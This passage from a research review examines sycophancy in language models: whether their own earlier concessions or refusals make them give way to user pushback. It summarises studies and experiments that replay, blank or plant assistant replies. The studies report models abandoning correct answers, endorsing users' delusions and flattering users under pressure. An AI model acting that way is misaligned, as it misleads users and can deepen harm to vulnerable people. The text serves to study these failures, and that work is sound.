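In a crude comparison based on the appendix, 79% of conversations ended with an endorsement if the model had endorsed the user's answer after the first or second push, compared with about 1% if it had resisted both times. This gap is not a reliable measure of the record effect because the two groups contain very different questions, much as in the 80–20 example. Models endorsed personal choices, such as a warm bath over a slow walk, in 77.0% of conversations, but gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3%. Personal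 choices accounted for more than half of all final endorsements.

The same counts show that models don't always stick to a concession. In 21% of the conversations with an early endorsement, the model had dropped it by the last turn, although the user was still pressing for it. The share was 42% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On questions with a right answer, the model returned to that answer in only 23% of the withdrawals.

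Yang and colleagues also make a rare comparison that accounts for difficulty. On hard logic puzzles that a model usually solved, it conceded in 3.0% of the conversations it had begun with the right answer. On puzzles it usually failed, it conceded in 38.6% of the conversations it had begun with the right answer by luck, and in 34.7% of those it had begun with a wrong one. Having given the right answer earlier did little to keep a model from conceding when it couldn't work the answer out. The 38.6% figure comes from only 70 conversations, and two models made 17 of the 27 concessions.

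In one added claim, the user falsely said that the model had agreed earlier in the conversation. Models gave way in 13.1% of those conversations, compared with 15.0% when the user only repeated the answer, so the false claim did not make them give way more often. A real concession might, since here the model's context included the earlier replies, which showed that it had never agreed.

### Late collapses under an adaptive user

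*SPINE* seems to contradict this early timing. On questions that contain a false assumption, it counts a collapse when the model asserts the false claim as a general truth. By turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%. By turn 25, the figures were 65%, 74% and 97%. Models often collapsed while their written reasoning still contained the correct position.

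These are running totals, which can only rise. The share of surviving conversations that collapse in each stretch is a better guide to whether a model weakens. Of the conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 had survived five turns, 34% collapsed in the next five. Of those in which it had survived 20 turns, only 7% collapsed in the last five. That doesn't mean that Claude grew firmer, because the questions on which it was weakest had already dropped out. Gemini's rate rose even though its weakest questions had dropped out too. It collapsed on 51% of the questions in the first five turns and on 86% of the remaining ones in the next five, so something in those conversations was probably making it more likely to collapse as they went on.

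The user's messages could also have caused the collapses. The simulated user reads each reply and chooses from 24 tactics, so a partial concession may lead to a more effective message next. In an experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model had collapsed by turn 5 on 50% of the questions with the full simulated user, on 33% when that user could choose from only four tactics, and on 20% with fixed scripts. The 13-point gap between the last two figures is the closest measure of the effect of adapting to the replies, although the wording of the messages differed too.

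*SPINE* can't show how a full concession affects later replies, because every run stops at the first collapse. It does contain partial concessions, and a judge model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position. These scores give little support to the idea that small concessions lead steadily to large ones. Claude Sonnet 5 lasted all 25 turns on 26 questions, but its position weakened sharply or stayed weak for a while in every one of those conversations. The same happened in 31 of the 35 conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra lasted all 25 turns. Drops in the score didn't reliably predict a later collapse, although the longest conversations also had the most turns in which a drop could occur.

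### Fixed scripts and the turn at which models fold

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models four prewritten messages in each of nine scenes, so the user's messages did not adapt to the models' replies. How soon the models gave way depended heavily on what the scene asked for. In the scene where a user requested a false doctor's note, 94% of the concessions came in the first reply. When a user planned to quit a job and trade shares for a living, every concession came in the third or fourth reply.

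In one scene, a nursing student in the last semester announces a plan to leave and run an Etsy shop, then asks in the third message, "Can you just be happy for me?" About four-fifths of the concessions in this scene came in the reply to that message, and most of them took back a warning without endorsing the plan. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way in both runs. GPT-6 Sol, for example, had warned the student twice before it gave way, so it had no earlier concession to follow. User pressure explains this better than the model's own earlier replies do, though the script can't separate the effect of the student's words from the effect of their coming third.

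Unlike the runs in *SPINE*, these conversations continue after a concession. But Parikh labels the whole transcript as a fold if any reply gives up the position, so the published rates don't show whether the model kept conceding. The scripted user messages also stop making sense after a concession. The student's last message, "Wow. Thanks for nothing. Glad I asked," fits a conversation in which the model has just refused, but GPT-6 Sol received it right after congratulating the student and apologising for its warnings. The model apologised again. It might have been continuing its concession or only responding to a user who sounded hurt.

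### Real conversations

In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Differences in topic explain little of this gap. Relationships, the topic with the most pushback, made up only 12% of the conversations. If pushback had no effect on sycophancy in either relationship conversations or the rest, the different mix of topics would produce a gap of only about one percentage point.

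The scoring may explain more of the difference between the two percentages. The automatic classifier considered, among other things, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only when a user challenges it. The percentages also don't show whether a sycophantic reply came before or after the pushback, whereas Anthropic's stress tests have a new model continue a conversation that has already turned sycophantic.

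Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, did use the order of messages. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, and had a language model label each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much the chatbot's messages depended on the human's earlier messages and how much on its own. In simplified notation, the chance $p_t$ that the chatbot's message $t$ endorses a delusion follows

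$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + \beta_H h_t + \beta_C c_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline for each person, and $h_t$ and $c_t$ are running totals of delusional messages from the human and the chatbot. The totals fade with every further chatbot message, each at its own rate:

$$c_t = e^{-\lambda_C}(c_{t-1} + d_{t-1}),$$

where $d_{t-1}$ is 1 if the chatbot's previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. The human's total works in the same way, except that it adds the delusional messages sent since the chatbot last spoke.

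The human's influence was strong but brief. According to the estimates, a delusional message from the human multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional by about 3.5, and this effect halves in less than half a turn. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds by about 2.6, but its effect takes two and a half turns to halve, so the effects of repeated messages accumulate. If both sides endorsed a delusion in every message, the chatbot's own messages would eventually add about 4.0 to the log-odds and the human's about 1.6. In the actual chats, the chatbot's messages added 1.09 on average and the human's added 0.24.

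This is the most direct support for the record explanation from unedited conversations, but it is still vulnerable to the problem in the 80–20 example. The model's baseline varies between people but not between one person's conversations. Someone may use the same chatbot for recipes one day and to discuss a theory of its sentience the next. The chatbot's earlier messages indicate which conversation is which, so the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself can include differences between the conversations.

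The labels may overstate the chatbot's share as well. A user who writes "go on" is asking for more of the same, but the message doesn't endorse anything, so it isn't counted in the human's total. The labelling model was also given the three messages before each one it judged, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages are.

Mehta and colleagues caution that dependence over time doesn't prove causation. They consider it unethical to experiment on users, since that would mean provoking delusions in them. They suggest testing chatbots by replaying real conversations, which puts no user at risk.

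## Evidence from replays with the assistant's turns blanked or removed

Researchers have already replayed conversations the way Mehta and colleagues suggest, though mostly with ordinary tasks rather than delusions or pushback. The simplest edit keeps the user's messages and removes the assistant's replies.

### Blanking every earlier reply

Li and colleagues gave five models 627 tasks, such as writing a program, querying a database or solving an arithmetic problem. Each model got each task once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns. Every model's average score was lower when the tasks came in pieces, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gets a task in pieces may answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on its guesses. To test whether the earlier replies contributed to the drop, the researchers replaced every assistant reply except the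 last with "Acknowledged" in the finished conversations and had the same model write the last reply again.

Over 2,973 replays, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). The changes were much larger on some types of task, with scores rising by 0.223 where the model had to call the right software functions and falling by 0.133 on programming. Scores fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 and rose for the other four models. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, blanking changed the result from fail to pass in 303 of 595 conversations, and from pass to fail in 195 of 1,329.

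Blanking also makes a conversation much shorter, which might help a model whatever the deleted text contained. To test this, Li and colleagues tried their length-matched filler in 264 conversations. The gain was 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one, so length doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for about half of it. Both gains are higher than 0.027, possibly by chance, since the interval for the short filler starts at 0.024.

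### Editing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, the researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. After each edit, they replayed the user's later messages and let the model write new replies to all of them. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score. In the average conversation, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt. The effect of an edit had almost no correlation with its distance from the last message.

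The 63.7% combines two kinds of task. In 157 of the conversations, the model had failed a task scored pass or fail, so an edit could only help or do nothing. At least one edit produced a pass in 76 of these, or 48.4%. The other 80 conversations had graded scores, where even a tiny rise counted as helpful, and 75 of them had a helpful edit. All the harmful edits must come from these 80 conversations, where they made up about a third of the edits on average.

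Some of the recoveries may be luck. The researchers tried about six edits per conversation, and if each edit had a 10% chance of producing a pass by luck alone, 47% of conversations would pass at least once. The models ran at the setting that minimises randomness, but their results still varied. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Rerunning each unedited conversation six times would show how many recover without any edit.

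### What "causal" means in a replay

Li and colleagues call these effects causal, meaning the change an edit produces given the user messages already in the conversation. That description is fair because they changed the replies themselves instead of comparing conversations that happened to differ. But the effects don't include how the user would have reacted to the changed replies. In the original conversations, a simulated user read each reply before choosing which piece of the task to reveal next, and the replay keeps those choices.

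The two kinds of edit also measure different effects. When the researchers blank every earlier reply, the model writes only the last one anew, so the score measures how the record directly affects that reply. When they blank a single reply, the model rewrites all the later ones, and those changes can also affect the last reply. In the original ten-question quiz, blanking the concession on Sydney would let the assistant reconsider Istanbul as well. Its fourth reply might then be firmer because both concessions were gone. To measure the effect of the Sydney concession alone, an experimenter would have to keep the Istanbul reply unchanged.

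### Real conversations with less of the assistant in them

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested the same idea on 350 real conversations from public chat logs. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the user's messages when given the full history and when given each of four reduced versions. The first version replaced each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary, the second kept only the latest exchange, the third kept all the user's messages but replaced each reply with a placeholder, and the fourth dropped the history. GPT-5 then judged which response was better.

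Three of the four models responded about as well with the summaries as with the full history, and the same was true with only the latest exchange. One model did about as well with the user's messages alone, and none did with no history. The effect of removing the assistant's replies depended on what the user wrote next. About 36% of the later messages were new requests, and models handled these about equally well without the earlier replies. On follow-ups, GPT-5.2's responses without the earlier replies won only about 30% of the comparisons. Pushback is a kind of follow-up, so it is among the messages for which removing the replies works worst.

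The replies in the chat logs came from other models, mostly larger commercial ones. When the researchers replaced them with each model's own replies, removing those replies improved the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Perhaps these models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies. But their replies were probably also worse than the logged ones, so removing them would have taken away less useful context.

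The study calls the harmful influence of old replies "context pollution". It occurs when a model relies too heavily on what it wrote before, so errors, invented facts or habits of style spread to later replies. In one example, a user asked for code to group data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. A judge model found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%.

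The most common form was "intent override", where the model keeps following an earlier reply even though the user has corrected it or asked for something else. This is almost the opposite of sycophancy, because the model's earlier replies make it less responsive to the user. A model with this habit might stick to its first mark in the quiz however often the student complained, and removing its earlier replies could make it easier to sway.

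To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages or code of the same length. All 96 of the polluted replies that they retested came out clean. This result was almost certain, since a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the text. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, which it called "unrelated garbage text". The researchers see this as a sign that the model treats whatever is in the assistant's turns as its own. For the earlier text to act as precedent, the model must also treat it as governing the present case, and here GPT-5.2 accepted the text as its own but rejected its content.

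### When keeping the replies lowers sycophancy

*Recalling Too Well* measured sycophancy directly and found that keeping the assistant's words reduced it. One of the memory systems it tested, Mem0, saves short snippets from earlier chats, mostly from the user's side. In those chats, a simulated user had expressed a mistaken view. The model then had to answer a related question that it could answer correctly without any history, and switching to the user's wrong answer counted as sycophancy. With Mem0's usual snippets, models switched on 41.0% of moral questions and 4.3% of science and medical questions. When the researchers made Mem0 draw on the assistant's replies too, the rates fell to 20.3% and 2.2%. The usual snippets had often included the user's mistake without the assistant's correction.

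To get the assistant's replies into Mem0, the researchers had to relabel them as user messages. The resulting memories typically presented the mistake and the correction as one conflicted opinion of the user's. Sycophancy still fell by about half, so a correction can help even when nothing marks it as the model's own. A record of resistance might therefore reduce sycophancy just by containing the right answer, even if the model doesn't treat it as a precedent.

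The study also comes close to comparing concessions with resistance. In one test, the model read the full earlier chat, without a memory system. It then gave sycophantic answers to 15.5% of the moral questions if the assistant in that chat had supported the user's view, and to 5.3% if the assistant had criticised it. However, the researchers produced these chats by having two models talk to each other, so the user's messages changed along with the assistant's. A user whom the assistant supports may well state the mistaken view more confidently, which could also raise sycophancy.

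### Why removal can work in either direction

Removing the assistant's replies deletes concessions and correct arguments alike, so the result depends on which of them the record contained. Suppose that a share $q$ of conversations have a record of concessions and the rest have a record of resistance. In the notation of the swap experiment, replacing every record with neutral filler changes the overall rate of giving way by

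$$p_n(k) - \left[q\,p_c(k) + (1-q)\,p_r(k)\right].$$

In the invented example, the rates after four pushbacks were 62% with concessions, 44% with filler and 30% with resistance. Blanking therefore lowers the rate by 18 points where the assistant had conceded and raises it by 14 points where it had resisted. If 70% of the records contain concessions and the rest contain resistance, the overall rate falls by about 8 points. If only 20% contain concessions, it rises by about 8 points. If 44% do, the two changes cancel and blanking seems to have no effect, even though the record effect is 32 points.

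The benefit of keeping replies in *Recalling Too Well* is consistent with the harm from context pollution, because the assistant's replies in that paper often contained corrections, while the polluted conversations contained errors that the model then repeated. The small average gain that Li and colleagues found also combines conversations that improved with others that got worse.

Neither their replays nor *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* can show how large the record effect is under pushback, because both measure task success and compare the original replies with blanked or removed ones instead of comparing concessions with refusals. In the quiz, blanking every reply would also erase the first mark, so the assistant would have to mark the answers from scratch instead of defending its earlier mark.

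### Unrelated text can raise agreement

A long record may also make a model more agreeable for reasons unrelated to concessions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without earlier conversation, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

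The researchers then put other conversations before the request for advice. Some were 38 students' real chats with GPT 4.1 Mini, which averaged about 34,000 tokens. Others were artificial chats about facts and writing tasks, joined at random to match the length of the students' chats. The artificial chats contained nothing about the user or the conflict, yet they raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The students' chats raised it by 25, 12 and 4 points in the same models. In GPT 5.1, the students' chats made no significant difference.

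It's not clear what in the artificial chats had this effect. Long input can make a model perform worse, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude 55% of the artificial chats for Llama because its replies turned into nonsense. Llama's 15-point rise may be a milder form of the same problem. Alternatively, an assistant that has answered one request after another may seem like a character that gives people what they want, and a user who asks "Was I wrong?" usually wants to hear "no". The earlier replies would then matter even though none of them was a concession.

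In blanking experiments, a drop in sycophancy could come from removing the concessions or merely from removing text. Filler of the same length helps distinguish these causes, but Li and colleagues used it only on tasks without pushback. Swapping replies for others of equal length avoids most of this problem.

### Editing the history as a remedy

Blanking the assistant's turns might stop a model from giving way, even if it can't explain why the model does so. Shnaidman (2026) tested this in *Reset Is Not Recovery* on seven open models and two multiple-choice tests, for 14 combinations of model and test, with 500 questions from each test. A user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, and Shnaidman then tried various ways of undoing the effect. A remedy succeeded for a model on a test if it brought the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers almost back to their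 levels in a conversation without pressure.

| Remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| Model receives an instruction to check its answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| The pressure and the replies to it are deleted | 14 |

The low numbers understate how much the verbal remedies did, because the standard was strict. On one test, Qwen2.5-14B gave the user's wrong answer a probability of 93% under pressure and 11% after the request to ignore it, compared with 8% in a clean conversation. This counts as a failure, although the request removed most of the effect. In other cases the request did little. On the harder test, Mistral-7B's probability fell from 92% to 75%, compared with 9% in a clean conversation.

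Deletion was almost certain to work, since it leaves the model with little more than the original question. It removes both the user's pressure and the model's answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects, as Shnaidman acknowledges. A useful next step would be to blank only the answers and keep the user's messages. Partial deletion did show that even a little pressure can have a large effect. In the five combinations with the largest lasting effects, the wrong answer's probability stayed 46 points above its clean level when the whole conversation remained, and 28 points above it when only the weakest push was left.

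Developers often can't delete the assistant's side of a conversation, because later work depends on it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) removed all of GPT-5.4's earlier turns on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use software tools. The success rate fell to zero because the results of the tool calls existed only in those turns. The paper's proposed method, which edits the history selectively before each reply, avoided the drop to zero, but the full history still worked best on this test.

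Selective editing requires a way to tell which replies to remove. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* trained a small classifier to predict when a model would benefit from its old replies. The system kept over 99% of the quality while using 87% of the tokens, but the classifier's individual predictions were not very reliable. An editor for sycophancy would have to recognise concessions, and if it read the whole conversation, the user's complaints might influence it too. It could instead check each claim separately, without reading the user's pushback. In the quiz, it would check whether Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and remove the reply that gave a point for that answer.

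Summaries are a less demanding option. In *Recalling Too Well*, replacing Mem0's snippets with a summary of what both sides had said reduced sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, a larger improvement than adding the assistant's replies to Mem0 did. But a summary can also preserve a concession. A model given the accurate summary "The assistant raised the mark to 8" might still treat 8 as the starting mark.

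Training could make it unnecessary to edit the conversation. *MAIGO* (2026) deletes a model's earlier replies, keeps the user's messages, and uses the shortened conversation as a reference when training the model on the full one. The aim is for the model to rely less on its earlier mistakes. The method was developed for tasks that users give in pieces over several messages, and it could have a drawback when users push back. A model that learned to ignore its earlier replies would be less influenced by its concessions, but it would also lose the support of its earlier refusals and the reasons it gave for them.

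Deleting a concession also leaves the user and the model with different versions of the conversation. If a developer removed the 7 and the 8 from the quiz, the student would still see both marks on the screen. If the assistant then insisted on 6 without mentioning the higher marks, it would seem to be denying what it had written. Openly withdrawing the higher marks would avoid this but leave them in the text. Shnaidman's verbal remedies also left the earlier answers in the text, and they rarely restored the model completely. However, the assistant did not take back its answer on its own initiative in any of them.

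## Evidence from planting or hiding the assistant's earlier answer

Blanking a reply shows what a model does without it. A swap experiment also lets the experimenter choose what the assistant appears to have said. A search in December 2026 found no swap experiment with the full crossed design, which would compare planted records of concession, resistance and neutral filler, each after one pushback and after several. Margolin's replays of the trading chats are still the closest. They replaced refusals with agreement and kept the other trader's messages.

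Several experiments control only the assistant's first answer. In the notation of the crossed design, they belong in an extra row for $k = 0$, because the test message is the user's first pushback and the record contains an answer but no concession or refusal. They therefore fill none of the original design's six cells. They are still relevant because they test whether a model's visible answer influences its next one, and if it didn't, earlier concessions could hardly matter either.

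### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt repeated the question and added made-up advice attributed to another language model. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out, and the researchers set its stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The assistant's turn showed Gemma's first answer in half of the prompts and "xx" in the other half. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each combination of these conditions.

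A final answer counts as a change of mind if it differs from the first, even when the first was hidden from the model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer on 13.1% of questions when its first answer was visible and on 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages. Since a blank answer adds no information, those changes come from randomness in sampling and small differences in the prompt.

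This comparison fills two cells in the extra row, one with an answer that stands and one with neutral filler, though it matches them imperfectly. The user's words differed slightly between the two conditions, because the prompt for the hidden answer told the model that "xx" had replaced it. Advice from a source with a known accuracy is also evidence, whereas pushback by definition offers none. Only the adviser with 50% accuracy resembles a user who merely objects, because its advice on a question with two options is no better than chance.

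The researchers compared the model's reaction with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability. Suppose the model gives its own answer probability $p$, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option. The model's answer should then have probability

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $a = 0.7$ this is 0.79, so the model should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too easily when its answer was hidden. With an adviser of 50% accuracy, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77. For advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold was 0.92 and 0.96. Disagreement moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it by about the right amount.

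A visible answer had the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence by about 0.21 although it gave no information about the city. When the adviser disagreed, this increase partly cancelled the model's excessive reaction to disagreement. Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it visible.

The effect of seeing the earlier answer varied between models. When the adviser disagreed, OpenAI's o1-preview changed its mind 81.8% of the time with its answer hidden and 36.2% with it visible, a pattern similar to Gemma's. GPT-4o's rate barely fell, from 87.9% with its answer hidden to 83.8% with it visible. Yet when the adviser's answer was blank, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones. Kumaran and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o follows a disagreeing adviser so readily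 that little else can make a difference.

### Putting a wrong answer in its place

The model might have kept its visible answer by copying it rather than re-evaluating the question. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always answered correctly. In some prompts, they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. A model that only copied would have changed both about equally often, so Gemma must have re-evaluated the numbers. It may have copied even less than these figures suggest, because the invented adviser supported the wrong number in about a third of the trials.

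The result rules out pure copying, but the model could still have a weaker bias towards whatever answer is visible. Suppose that showing the model an answer always adds 3 to that answer's log-odds. On the number task, the model's knowledge might favour the right answer by 7. A planted wrong answer would reduce this to 4, and the model would still correct it 98% of the time. On a latitude question, the model's knowledge might favour one option by only 1. It would choose that option 73% of the time with no answer visible, and 98% of the time if shown that option as its earlier answer. The same bias would therefore produce both results. Planting wrong answers on the latitude questions would be a harder test, since a bias of this size would make the model keep 88% of them.

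Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 latitudes of made-up cities in the prompt, so that the facts, like the earlier answer, were in the text. Gemma changed its answer on 17.2% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. This 16-point gap is close to the 19-point gap in the main experiment, so the source of the facts doesn't seem to matter much.

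The gap disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise reports up to 26% more confidence in a model's own answer than in the same answer from a user.

Consistency of this kind would explain only part of what a concession might do. In the twenty-question quiz, an assistant that sticks to its latest visible mark would defend the first 12 more firmly than one that couldn't see it. After conceding a point for Sydney, it would tend to stick to 13, which could explain why models seldom return to a correct answer after giving it up. But this tendency gives it no reason to go on to 14 or accept Vancouver. For that, the assistant would have to be consistent with its earlier act of giving way rather than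 with its latest answer, and these experiments contain no such act for it to repeat.

### Planting both verdicts

Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves in every trial. They tested 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from 10 families of open models. The checkpoints form 30 lineages, each running from early training to a released model. In one of the 240 short stories they used, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is dangerously allergic to nuts, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai ran each story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable" as the assistant's first answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without naming the other one ("Are you sure?"), or made a neutral remark about looking at the question again. Finally, the user asked for a final verdict, and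 Huang and Cai compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words.

Planting both verdicts separates two behaviours that a count of changed answers combines. Capitulation is how much more often the model drops the planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. Deference is how much the second verdict follows the user's opinion when the planted verdict is held fixed, whether or not the user agrees with the planted verdict. The invented figures below give the chance that the second verdict is "wrong".

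| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | Neutral remark | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| Acceptable | 70% | 20% | 5% |

After an opposing opinion, this model drops the planted verdict 70% of the time in both rows. After the neutral remark, it does so 15% of the time in one row and 20% in the other. Its capitulation is the difference between 70% and the 17.5% average, or 52.5 points. If the user says "wrong" instead of "acceptable", the chance that the model answers "wrong" rises by 65 points in both rows. Huang and Cai count half of that rise, here 32.5 points, as deference.

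They also define commitment, which is half the change that comes from planting the other verdict while the user's line stays fixed. In the table, the gap between the rows is 65 points after the neutral remark and 25 points after either opinion, so commitment falls from 32.5 to 12.5. The three quantities fit together exactly:

$$S = \delta + (\kappa_n - \kappa).$$

Here $S$ is capitulation, $\delta$ is deference, $\kappa_n$ is commitment after the neutral remark, and $\kappa$ is commitment after a stated opinion. The invented figures give 32.5 + (32.5 − 12.5) = 52.5.

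Commitment is a kind of record effect, because only the assistant's turn changes. The formula therefore divides capitulation into deference, which is the pull towards the user's words, and lost commitment, which is the weakening of the record effect. For OLMo-3 7B, before its developers trained it as an assistant, capitulation was 0.54 and deference was 0.42, which leaves 0.12 for lost commitment. Since commitment is half the gap between the planted verdicts, a user's opinion must have shrunk that gap by about 24 points. Pressure weakened the record effect here, whereas in the invented swap experiment the effect grew between one pushback and four.

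This study fills the cells in the extra row for two opposite answers that stand, under several different user lines. It has no filler and no concession. The planted verdict "acceptable" has the same content as a concession to a user who thinks the peanuts were acceptable, but it isn't a concession because the assistant gives it before hearing from that user. One of the two planted verdicts is usually worse, so the measure of capitulation also counts a model that abandons a bad verdict.

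### What changes during training

In most of the lineages, Huang and Cai found capitulation before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example replies and on people's preferences between replies. Many researchers blame sycophancy on that stage. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added text containing instructions. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was present at the earliest checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until training on example replies raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Over all of post-training, capitulation typically changed by about 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

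The average doesn't show which stories a model gives way on. For each story, Huang and Cai measured how much the opposing opinion raised the log-odds of the model dropping the planted verdict. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the released model's results story by story, beyond what its answers without pressure predict.

They made this comparison for six released models that share an original model with others. Each model's own checkpoint from preference training, a late stage of post-training, removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error. The best other model with the same origin removed at most 44%, and the original model at most 15%. For the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. An experimenter who picks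 the most informative questions for one model may therefore learn little from them about a closely related model.

Training can also reverse the effect of the planted verdict. When the user merely asked again for a final verdict, planting "wrong" made the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B less likely to answer "wrong", but made the Think version, which was trained to reason before answering, more likely to do so. Perhaps the Instruct version learned that users repeat a question when the first answer was bad, although the study doesn't test for a cause. The choice-supportive pull that Kumaran and colleagues observed therefore isn't a general property of language models. A model that moves away from its own verdict when asked again might also move away from a concession, so a swap experiment on it could find a reversed record effect.

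### Does answering first protect a model?

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave way to false medical claims more often when the user raised the claim after the model had answered than when the user included it in the first message. The study gave five open models 500 questions, each with a false claim that contradicted the correct answer. The models gave way in 6.99% of the usable trials when the user challenged their answer with the claim, and in 2.53% when the claim came first. If a visible earlier answer made models more likely to keep it, the rate should have been lower after they had answered.

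These two percentages measure different events. For the challenges, the researchers kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, so giving way meant abandoning that answer. When the claim came first, they also kept questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. That should raise the claim-first percentage, so it can't explain why the challenge percentage is higher. The scoring might explain some of the difference. A reply to the opening message counted as sycophantic only if it got the medical question wrong, whereas a reply to a challenge counted if it shifted towards the false claim.

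Invented sources also affected opening claims and challenges differently. Adding several raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came first but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when it came as a challenge, so models gave up an answer most often after a bare contradiction. They were more likely to give way to a challenge when their written reasoning revisited the earlier answer. Having that answer in the conversation may have led the models to doubt it as well as defend it. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier study using the same medical questions, found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

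Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison in *Talked Out of the Truth*, using questions about images such as clock faces, geometry problems and medical slides. In both set-ups, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure. The user asserted a wrong answer in five ways, from a plain statement to a claim of authority. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five ways.

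| Model | Wrong answer in the first message | Wrong answer after the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

The five models average 39% in the first column and 37% in the second, but individual models show large differences in both directions. Answering first made Grok much firmer and Claude less firm. The form of pressure also mattered. A claim of authority swayed Grok in 39.3% of cases when it came in the first message, but in only 1.0% when it came after Grok had answered. An expression of strong confidence swayed Claude in 14.4% of cases in the first message and 42.1% after it had answered.

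Both columns cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain these results. But in the second set-up the user also asked the model to reconsider, and the study has no comparison in which the user asked it to reconsider without suggesting an answer. Claude might have changed some of its answers even without a wrong suggestion, although a model that changed its answers at random would not always choose the user's.

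*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compares two set-ups in which the model can see its first answer. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and another model supplied a conflicting answer with its reasoning. In one set-up, the user presented this reasoning as a follow-up to the first answer. In the other, the model received both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer in 56.1% of the follow-ups and 43.6% of the side-by-side comparisons. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it less often in the follow-ups (37.6%) than in the side-by-side comparisons (46.1%).

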